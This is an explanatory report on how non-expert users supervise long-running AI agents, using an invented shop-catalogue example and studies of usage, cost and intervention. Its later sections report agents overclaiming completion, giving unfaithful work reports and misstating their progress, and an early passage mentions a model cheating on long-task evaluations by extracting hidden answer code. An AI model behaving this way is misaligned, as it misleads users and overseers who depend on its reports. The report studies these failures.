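# How non-expert users judge the progress of long-running AI agents and decide when to intervene

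## What does supervising a long-running agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by using tools to do things like browse websites, edit files and run programs. A run is everything the agent does in response to a user's instruction, until it sends its closing message or the user stops it. In 2026, a run can last hours, and some last days. The user supervises the run, even though they often could not have done the work themselves and cannot easily check it. They have to decide whether to let the run continue, correct it, spend more money on it or end it, based on whatever they can see of it.

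Few studies have followed non-experts supervising an agent over several days. Most of the evidence comes from shorter runs, software developers, or older research on automation and failing projects, and it only partly applies here.

In an invented example, the owner of a homeware shop is moving to new online-shop software. The old catalogue is a spreadsheet of 4,000 products with inconsistent names, missing measurements and categories that nobody has tidied in years. The owner asks an agent to rebuild it by writing a description for each product, filling the gaps from suppliers' websites, sorting everything into categories and producing a file that the new software can load. The owner expects this to take three days and has set aside $300, or about 65 seconds and 7.5 cents per product. They know the stock well because they bought all of it, but they have never prepared a database import.

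### How a run works

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. A program combines the user's instruction, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message. In the shop's case, one pass might open the spreadsheet, the next might fetch a supplier's page about a lamp, and a third might write the lamp's height into a row.

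The loop has no fixed length. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. The obvious obstacle to a long run is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives that model's limit as 1 million tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of one). When the record of a Codex run grows past a set threshold, the program replaces it with a shorter version and continues, a step called compaction. Users of an early version had to trigger compaction by hand, but it is now automatic. Agents can also start other agents, known as subagents, which each run their own loop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that newer model worked on loosely defined engineering tasks for days in the company's own tests and could coordinate more than a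 thousand subagents.

A run ends when the model writes a closing message, and the basic loop requires no outside check before that. The real product is usually in the files the agent has changed, not in that message. The trace, the record of the run that the user can read, contains less than the model works from. Codex shows summaries of the model's reasoning but keeps the reasoning itself, and part of the compacted history, encrypted. It also gives the model a tool for updating a task plan, so a list of completed steps on the screen may be the model's own account of its work.

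### What the user pays for

Providers charge by the token because every token takes computation. Long runs are expensive because the model receives the whole record again at each pass through the loop. If every pass adds *k* tokens, the model processes a total of *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* passes, so doubling the number of passes roughly quadruples the total. With 1,000 new tokens per pass, a run of 200 passes leaves a record of 200,000 tokens, but the model processes about 20 million tokens along the way.

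To reduce this cost, providers store the part of the record that the model has already processed in a cache and charge much less for reusing it. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $0.20 per million input tokens read from the cache, and $40 per million output tokens. The 20 million tokens above would cost about $160 at the full input price and about $4 at the cache price. TechSpot, citing Anthropic, reports that cached material can make up half or more of the tokens in some long tasks.

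At these prices, the shop owner's $300 buys 7.5 million output tokens, 37.5 million fresh input tokens or 1.5 billion cached input tokens, and any real run uses a mixture. A budget of 7.5 cents per product would pay for 1,875 output tokens. That is ample for a product description, but the budget also has to cover reading the supplier's page, reasoning about it and fixing mistakes.

### How long runs last and what they cost

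OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the newest first-hand figures, which cover the company's own research organisation. By mid-August, the median member, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The organisation's agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work, up from less than one before June. Fortune (2026) took the gap between typical and heavy users to mean that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. As The Rundown AI pointed out, these figures measure how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce.

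*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a wider study from June, uses Codex usage records to compare OpenAI's staff with outside customers. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours, and the total at the 99th percentile was about 71 hours. Totals can exceed 24 hours because they add together the time of agents working side by side. They leave out pauses of more than 30 minutes and do not show how long any single run lasted. A total of 71 hours could come from three agents working almost around the clock or from dozens of short jobs.

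The median user outside OpenAI ran Codex only occasionally during the day, and about 64% of individual users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. But daily running time at the 99th percentile of individual users grew by about half over the study period.

Many runs are far shorter than three days. The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small, well-bounded jobs when working on software already in business use, and these typically took from a few dozen seconds to a minute. Prototypes and advanced users' longer tasks took 15 to 25 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a simulated running time of roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office-type computer work, down from about 75 for the previous model.

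At the other extreme, *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack) describes a single prompt that set off 23 hours of work, with 22 long-lived helper agents using most of the tokens. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) collects reports of individual users with monthly bills above $150,000. Both are anecdotes, and people tend to publish the startling ones. By comparison, the shop owner's run is unusually long but cheap, since $100 a day is about a sixth of what the median OpenAI researcher uses.

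The best data on heavy agent use thus describe people quite unlike the shop owner. OpenAI's employees know the models well, share advice with colleagues and have no usage limits. Johnston and colleagues call the company unrepresentative and offer it as a view of what use may look like once obstacles such as unfamiliarity and usage limits are gone. Its figures show how much work people hand over when they do not pay the bill, so they are a poor guide to how someone spending their own $300 would behave.

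### Human time and running time

News reports often describe agents as able to do "a week of work", meaning work that would take a person a week. The phrase goes back to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays skilled professionals to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent one or two.

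METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A model's time horizon is less useful to a supervisor than it seems, partly because the 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a single task does not know which of these groups it belongs to.

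A model's long-task score also depends on how cheating is scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives three results for one model: 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Cheating means gaining a better score by exploiting faults in the test or by using methods the task forbids. METR (2026) reports that in one case the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

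Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a sample from individual Codex users. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users sent at least one request estimated at eight or more hours of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises treating such estimates as directional. They show people delegating bigger pieces of work, but they do not imply that a quarter of users leave an agent running all day. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work, so users tend to hand over the largest piece before they have seen anything the agent produces.

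The catalogue fits awkwardly into this scheme. At ten minutes per product, a person would need about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. But METR would not call it a 670-hour task, because it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the owner's job is a ten-minute task done 4,000 times, which is well within reach of current models. An agent can get nearly every row right and still fail at the hard part, which is using one set of categories and one way of treating sizes and colours throughout, and producing one file that loads.

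### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is someone who lacks the knowledge to check the work at hand, whatever their skill in other fields. Job titles don't reliably identify non-experts, because people use agents for work outside their own field. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of the work its staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. An accountant can see whether an agent's draft budget makes sense, but may be unable to tell whether an agent-written program for merging the company's sales records drops a row. A software engineer who asks an agent to interpret a lease may likewise be unable to check the answer.

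This group is probably growing quickly. OpenAI reports that the number of individual Codex users whose requests were mostly about something other than software development rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. That growth started from a low base, and it doesn't directly measure how many users are unable to check an agent's work, since many of these people use agents for work they understand.

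A user can also be expert in one part of a run and not in another. The shop owner will notice at once, and sooner than an engineer would, that a description calls a stoneware bowl porcelain. But they can't tell whether the import file encodes prices correctly, at least until a €40 vase is listed in the new shop at €4,000.

### Four judgements

Suppose that after the first day, with a third of the time gone, the agent reports 1,500 products finished (37.5% of the rows) and the account shows $90 spent (30% of the money). To tell whether this is the good news it appears to be, the owner has to make four judgements: whether the work is advancing, whether it is still the right work, whether it is worth its cost, and whether to act now.

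Work advances when less remains to be done before the catalogue is usable. The row count is only weak evidence of this. If the agent has spent the last six hours rewriting the same 1,500 rows because the file will not load, the work has stagnated, even though the trace will be full of activity and the bill will keep rising. Loading a small part of the file into the new software would reveal more about progress than the row count does.

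A run can also advance steadily towards the wrong result. The agent might have merged the blue and green versions of each mug into one product, which leaves the catalogue tidy but doesn't suit a shop that counts its stock by colour. Drift is a gradual departure of this kind from what the user asked for or would accept. The owner can judge whether the merge is wrong more easily than an outside engineer because they know how the shop works, but they still have to check a mug's listing to notice it.

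The owner can't recover the $90 already spent, so they should compare the remaining cost with the value of a finished catalogue, and with alternatives such as paying a freelancer or moving only the 800 products that sell. The first day's rate suggests a total of $240, but that assumes the remaining products resemble the first 1,500, and agents' costs are hard to predict even if they do.

Supervising an agent also involves deciding when to intervene, which means doing anything that changes the run, such as correcting, pausing, taking over, restarting or stopping it. Even successful runs often need this; at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. The user has to weigh the harm from waiting against the disruption from acting. The merged mugs need correcting promptly, because at the planned pace the agent adds some 55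 products an hour, and any with colour variants will need redoing. Correcting a slightly pompous tone in the descriptions can wait until the evening.

Intervening also has drawbacks, some of which the user can't see. Bolin lists mid-run changes that can make the cache useless, such as switching models. If the record is 500,000 tokens long, reading it on the next pass would then cost about $4 instead of ten cents, which is a small sum if it happens once. The owner's attention is scarcer than money, because they have a shop to run during the day and will be asleep for a good part of the three days.

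## How do people watch their agents, and when do they step in?

The largest records of people supervising agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how long users let the agent work uninterrupted and how often they interrupt it. A second Anthropic study, from June, relates users' knowledge to how their sessions turn out. Both studies cover a single company's product, which people use mostly for software, and both rely on a Claude model to read and classify the sessions.

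### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic measured how long agents work per turn, which begins when the agent starts work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

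*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a more recent, independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Direct observation has not covered longer periods. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) asked developers to bring tasks that would fit into 40 minutes and left longer supervision to future work.

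Nearly everyone in these records gets a chance to check the agent's work within an hour, usually within a minute or two, because the agent stops. The shop owner sends one instruction and may not hear from the agent until the third day, so they have to decide for themselves when to check its work.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, though users could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

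Anthropic explains these seemingly contradictory trends by treating interruptions as a replacement for approvals, not as a separate sign of how closely someone is watching. Suppose the catalogue agent is about to delete a column of old stock codes. If the owner has kept approvals on, they can refuse the deletion beforehand and don't need to interrupt. With approvals off, they can object only if they notice the deletion in the trace and interrupt the agent.

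Longer turns could produce the same pattern without any change in how closely users watch. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting during each stretch of work, a turn two stretches long has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of an interruption. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

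Users sometimes approve an action without thinking about it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. A permission prompt often shows a technical command, and users may see dozens in an afternoon. The shop owner would quickly reject a plan to merge all colour variants into single products, but would probably approve the command that carries it out.

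Anthropic published the 97% figure while arguing for a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. However, its own test also found that paid testers let most planted dangerous commands through. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default used an automatic check that blocks actions it classes as risky and allows the rest. Before then, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. New users may therefore never go through the stage of approving every step, which makes the February figures a weaker guide to how they will learn to supervise.

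### What makes people step in

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons behind a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing (7%), or had changed their requirements (5%). An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that a run is going badly. Non-experts are poorly placed to make the most common kind of interruption because it takes technical knowledge. Anyone can see that an agent is slow, but one that seems stuck may be waiting for a long calculation.

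Agents can also stop themselves. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or other access (12%) or get approval (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted. This could help people who can't tell when a run needs their attention.

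Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order in their Claude Code data, where users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and the agent stopped to ask in only about 3%. The two datasets cover different people and periods, and no published work yet explains the disagreement. Anthropic itself warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. For now, users can't safely assume that their instructions were clear just because the agent didn't ask about them.

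In Baumann and colleagues' data, users made most corrections after a turn had ended. They corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure in about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Waiting until the end of a turn is efficient when the agent stops every 20 seconds, but during a three-day run it means users don't discover a problem until the third day.

People do seem to step in during longer tasks. In OpenAI's own research organisation, over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first seven months of 2026 included at least one intervention. The hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent ran. A classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain cases. Because the figure covers only successes, it doesn't show that the interventions made the tasks succeed. At Anthropic, the average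 number of interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions evidently doesn't measure how well someone supervises.

### What people do while they wait

Usage logs record clicks and messages, but not whether anyone is looking at the screen. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But participants felt that watching wasted their time, and they mostly found the agents' traces unreadable. One participant who could not evaluate what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it."

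Leaving was not much better. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, but they could not plan around the wait because they did not know whether it would last seconds or an hour. One person regularly missed the end of a run even while watching for it.

The same researchers then observed 16 people who used agents to make short videos or small web tools. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. They were sharing the agent's tab with a researcher, although the researcher had encouraged them to behave naturally. People who leave this often during such short waits are unlikely to watch a day-long run continuously.

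Even people with the technical knowledge to follow an agent's trace may not read it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step, and people tended to monitor the agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or stopped reading it because there was too much. The 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They did some of this work before the run by setting limits and planning with the agent, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

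### Checking the work afterwards

Some users don't try to watch their agents work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, lets the agent run, and then examines the results, traces and logs.

One task used recordings of fruit flies under a light that went on and off. The agent was supposed to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range. The team discovered only by going through the agent's procedure that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so someone checking only the results would have accepted the work.

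Going through the procedure is laborious, however. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The lead researcher in the laboratory, whom they call Ryo, therefore looks first for signs of error that are quick to check. For a task about leg movements, he plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't, an earlier step in the analysis is wrong.

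The check takes seconds and requires knowledge of flies rather than code, which makes it a promising model for non-experts. The shop owner could similarly look up ten products they know by heart. But the method misses some errors. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, and Ryo's plot would still look plausible. The shop owner would notice if every photograph in the catalogue had moved down a row, but might not notice if the tax codes had.

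The team also debated how much of the method to spell out in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt but used more tokens with a detailed one. Non-experts often can't write the detailed prompt because they don't know the method. These scientists had the relevant expertise, and examining the agent was their job, so their experience shows what careful review can find under favourable conditions.

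### Expertise and success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model rated the user's expertise in each transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they more often corrected the agent or were corrected by it. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce.

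A session was a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. A session was in trouble if it showed clear evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group.

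| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

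Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Occupation matters less. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else. This is encouraging for someone like the shop owner, who knows the stock but can't program.

The method probably produces some of the gap between novices and experts, though. A user who asks the agent to run tests gets a higher expertise rating, and passing tests also count as evidence of success. Users whom the agent has to correct get a lower rating, and such corrections may happen more often in sessions that are going badly for other reasons. Anthropic's comparisons can't remove this overlap, because the expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript. Anthropic also couldn't see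 whether anyone used the results later.

### Do novices give up too early?

The 19% abandonment rate may not mean that novices should persist, because it doesn't measure when or why users left. Anthropic describes novices as more likely to give up when they are struggling, and thinks part of the value of expertise is being able to steer the agent back on course. But it counts a troubled session as abandoned if the model judged it a failure and the agent had written no code. That can include a novice who closes a session after five minutes and starts a new one with a clearer request, but it excludes someone who gives up after three hours and 2,000 lines of code.

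The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much quitting could matter. If 60% of novices' troubled sessions at least partly succeeded and 19% were abandoned, then about 74% of those they did not abandon at least partly succeeded (60 ÷ 81). The same calculation gives 84 to 87% for users at intermediate level and above. Leaving out abandoned sessions shrinks the gap from about 20 percentage points to between 10 and 13. This probably still overstates the role of quitting, because the calculation assumes that abandoned sessions would have gone as well as the others, but people are more likely to abandon sessions that look hopeless.

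Many attempts to get a stuck agent working again are probably hopeless, at least for the person making them. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of people who build software by conversing with an AI model, describes "prompt spirals" in which the agent repeatedly suggests the same failed approach. An experienced programmer can break out of a spiral by finding the fault. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals, and found that the less experienced relied more on sending another prompt and had more difficulty understanding the code when something broke. For them, continuing often means trying again with no better information than before. Experts can get stuck too. One developer quoted in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) said that agents' failures in unfamiliar domains can take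 a long time to resolve.

Whether to keep trying also depends on what the user needs. If a partly working result is useful, the 60% success rate in troubled novice sessions is a reason to try a little longer. A user who needs a result they can confirm has reason to look for help, given the 4% rate of confirmed success. For example, an import file that loads most of the catalogue might save the shop owner weeks, but a payroll program is useless unless it pays all the staff correctly.

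Other evidence does not establish that novices quit unusually quickly. Fawzy and colleagues included abandoning tasks in a set of questions about users' experiences, and the three groups' answers to the set were broadly similar. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) classified 132 experiences reported online and found that 11% involved code breaking down or the user abandoning the work. Some users gave up rather than debug code that was too complex or inconsistent to fix. Another 13% involved a struggle with prompts, in some projects over dozens or hundreds of attempts, so inexperienced users can also be persistent. However, people who post about their projects are hardly a representative sample.

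The claim that novices quit too early is therefore unproven, and having fewer ways to continue more likely explains much of the 19%. An experiment could test the claim by giving some struggling novices a fixed amount of extra time and credit, then comparing their results with those of novices left to decide for themselves. It would need to include long runs, because people lose little by leaving a short session. The shop owner, by contrast, has already spent $90 and waited a day, and money already spent can make people stay with a failing project when they should leave.

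## Can an agent's own progress reports be trusted?

On the first evening, the shop owner's main evidence is the agent's own message that it has finished 1,500 products. A progress report is any signal from an agent about how much it has done, what is left or whether it has finished. Agents commonly give six kinds.

| Signal | Example | What would make it true | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
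| Step narration | "Adding lamp heights from the supplier's site" | The agent did this, and the heights match the site | The owner, by comparing a few lamps |
| Checked-off plan | "Categories: done" | The result exists and meets the request | The owner for categories, a specialist for the import file |
| Percentage | "37.5% complete" | 62.5% of the total work remains | Nobody until the end, unless it only counts rows |
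| Time estimate | "Two more days" | The run ends in two days | Anyone, but only afterwards |
| Stated confidence | "90% sure the file will load" | About nine in ten such statements prove right | Someone with records of many runs |
| Claim to be done | "The catalogue is ready" | The work meets every requirement | The owner in part, by loading the file and checking familiar products |

Overclaiming means reporting that more work is done, tested or working than the record supports. An agent can overclaim without intending to deceive, so researchers can measure overclaiming by comparing the agent's report with what it did.

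### Reports of the current stage

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can report which stage of a task they have reached. They used τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent handles customer-service requests while another program plays the customer. They left the tasks unchanged but told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

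- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: it is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
- POST_OBS: it has changed something, but the task is not finished.
- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

To find the true stage at a given message, the researchers started a fresh copy of the simulated company's systems, replayed the conversation up to that message and read the state of the systems. They looked at the agent's tag only afterwards. For example, if the customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second and the measured speed was 27.5, the task was unfinished whatever the agent reported. The systems look the same whether an agent is gathering information or about to act, so the researchers accepted either of the first two tags until something in the systems changed.

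Of the eleven models that did the full set of tasks for a simulated phone company, four omitted the tag for their current stage from roughly 90% or more of their messages. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 almost always included it. Their tags were correct in 91–99% of reports before acting and 87–89% after completion, but in only 6–12% of reports in between. Among the five models that were least accurate in this middle stage, 82–90% of the wrong tags there named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest marked the task complete too early. A user relying on these tags would often think the agent had not changed anything yet, and that stopping it would leave everything as it was.

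Newer models had the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right in 74–100% of mid-task reports but only 48–64% of reports after completion, when all their wrong tags named an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra went from 100% to 48%. (It also wrapped its tags in extra formatting that broke the rules, so these figures depend on the researchers removing the wrapper.)

Some of these late errors may reflect a different definition of "completed". Except in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, the newer models almost always named an earlier stage until the customer indicated the problem was solved. Waiting for the customer's confirmation is arguably sensible, though Wang and colleagues did not establish that this explains the errors. For the shop owner, such an error would mean paying for unnecessary work, which is usually less harmful than publishing an unfinished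 catalogue.

In a second test, the researchers wrote the conversations themselves to control exactly when a report was due. One scenario asked the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants, with a report due after the move. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did clearly worse before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Here they failed mostly by leaving out the report or going straight on to the next action. Telling the models the task's true stage did not generally close the gap, so losing track of the task was not the only cause.

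In the same scripted test, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. If a supplier's website blocks the catalogue agent and the owner asks a freelancer to find the missing measurements, the agent might declare the catalogue complete while the measurements are still missing.

Wang and colleagues scored stages because they could read the correct stage at any moment from the company's systems. A percentage usually can't be checked this way, because saying that a repair is 60% complete requires knowing how much work remains, including problems nobody has discovered yet. The researchers note that an earlier attempt to have agents report percentages ran into this difficulty on tasks judged only by their final outcome. The owner can check the catalogue's 37.5% only because it counts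 rows, not the work that remains.

These were short simulated conversations, so the results don't show how accuracy changes over a run of several days. They do show that an agent can do a task well while misreporting its progress. In one successful GPT-5.5 run, both mid-task reports wrongly indicated that the agent had not changed anything yet.

### Claims that the work is done

A user who can't follow a run may rely almost entirely on the agent's closing message. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test, OverclaimBench, to compare these messages with what agents did. They gave 12 models five jobs that each required reviewing a folder of files, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The jobs were feasible, and all the files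 for each job fitted into every model's context window. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

The researchers recorded every tool call and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Another model then compared the agent's final report with the list of opened files. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the review. In 27.5% it didn't mention that it had left files unopened, and in only 19.6% did it admit this. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opened every file in 25 of its 100 runs. In the other 75, it admitted the review was incomplete 13 times, didn't mention it 14 times and claimed a complete review 48 times.

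The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that acknowledged that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%. An honest report therefore doesn't imply better work, but its reader knows that the remaining files still need review.

Using subagents did not solve the problem. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review, the models opened every file in more of the reviews, but 83–100% of each model's incomplete reviews were still misleading. This is a concern for long runs, in which the agent writing the closing message may have seen little of the work.

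The 67.9% figure comes from jobs that Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so it is not a general rate of unfinished work. An agent can also sometimes do a good review without opening every file. The more useful finding for a supervisor is that agents usually did not disclose the gaps they left. For every model, at least 59% of incomplete reviews came with misleading reports.

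*Reports from real work*

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) found the problem in everyday use too. The researchers checked 435 reports from developers' SWE-chat sessions against the agents' earlier actions. They found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 100 reports contained more than one such claim. The rate was higher in OverclaimBench, where about 55% of all runs, complete or not, ended in a misleading report. Yang and colleagues also counted smaller errors, such as a wrong explanation of a fault, but they studied ordinary requests, while OverclaimBench's jobs were designed to be demanding.

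In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a set of proposed changes waiting for a project to accept them. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. The tests did not check where the work was uploaded. The developer noticed the error because the pull request's page still showed conflicts.

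A non-expert could have caught some of the other errors. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. When the user questioned this, the agent recounted and found 10. The shop owner could check a sum like that without knowing anything about import files.

Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims from cases where a user challenged an agent and the agent admitted a mistake. About 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. The sample leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may well be different. Resolving a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded work by the agent, though half the cases took less than six minutes.

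*How much is a "done" worth?*

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that on AppWorld, a test involving everyday apps, agents that gave an explicit completion signal claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The share of all completion claims that are false is a different figure, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks, always reports those successes, and claims success in 75.8% of its failures, about 16% of its completion claims are false (0.2 × 0.758 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.758)). If it succeeds only half the time, about 43% are false. A completion claim therefore deserves less trust when the agent is less likely to manage the task, but non-experts find that likelihood hard to judge.

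Advani found that agents falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks, where they reported completion after looking around only briefly.

Asking a second model to check the first one's work helps less than users might hope if the second model judges the report by how it sounds. Advani found that AI judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full record and a set of checks based on common reporting errors, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. It caught 60% when they gave it the same record and only asked whether it could find any. The checks came from the same collection of sessions as the reports, so they may work less well elsewhere.

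An accurate report of passing tests can also mislead. In Wang, Qian and colleagues' *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents from a written request and two example cases. Those that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples produced agents that averaged 9.9 on new cases. Building an agent is much harder than filling in a catalogue, but the shop owner runs a similar risk if they judge the work by ten sample products they gave the agent at the start. They would learn more by checking ten products chosen afterwards.

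### Mistaking change for improvement

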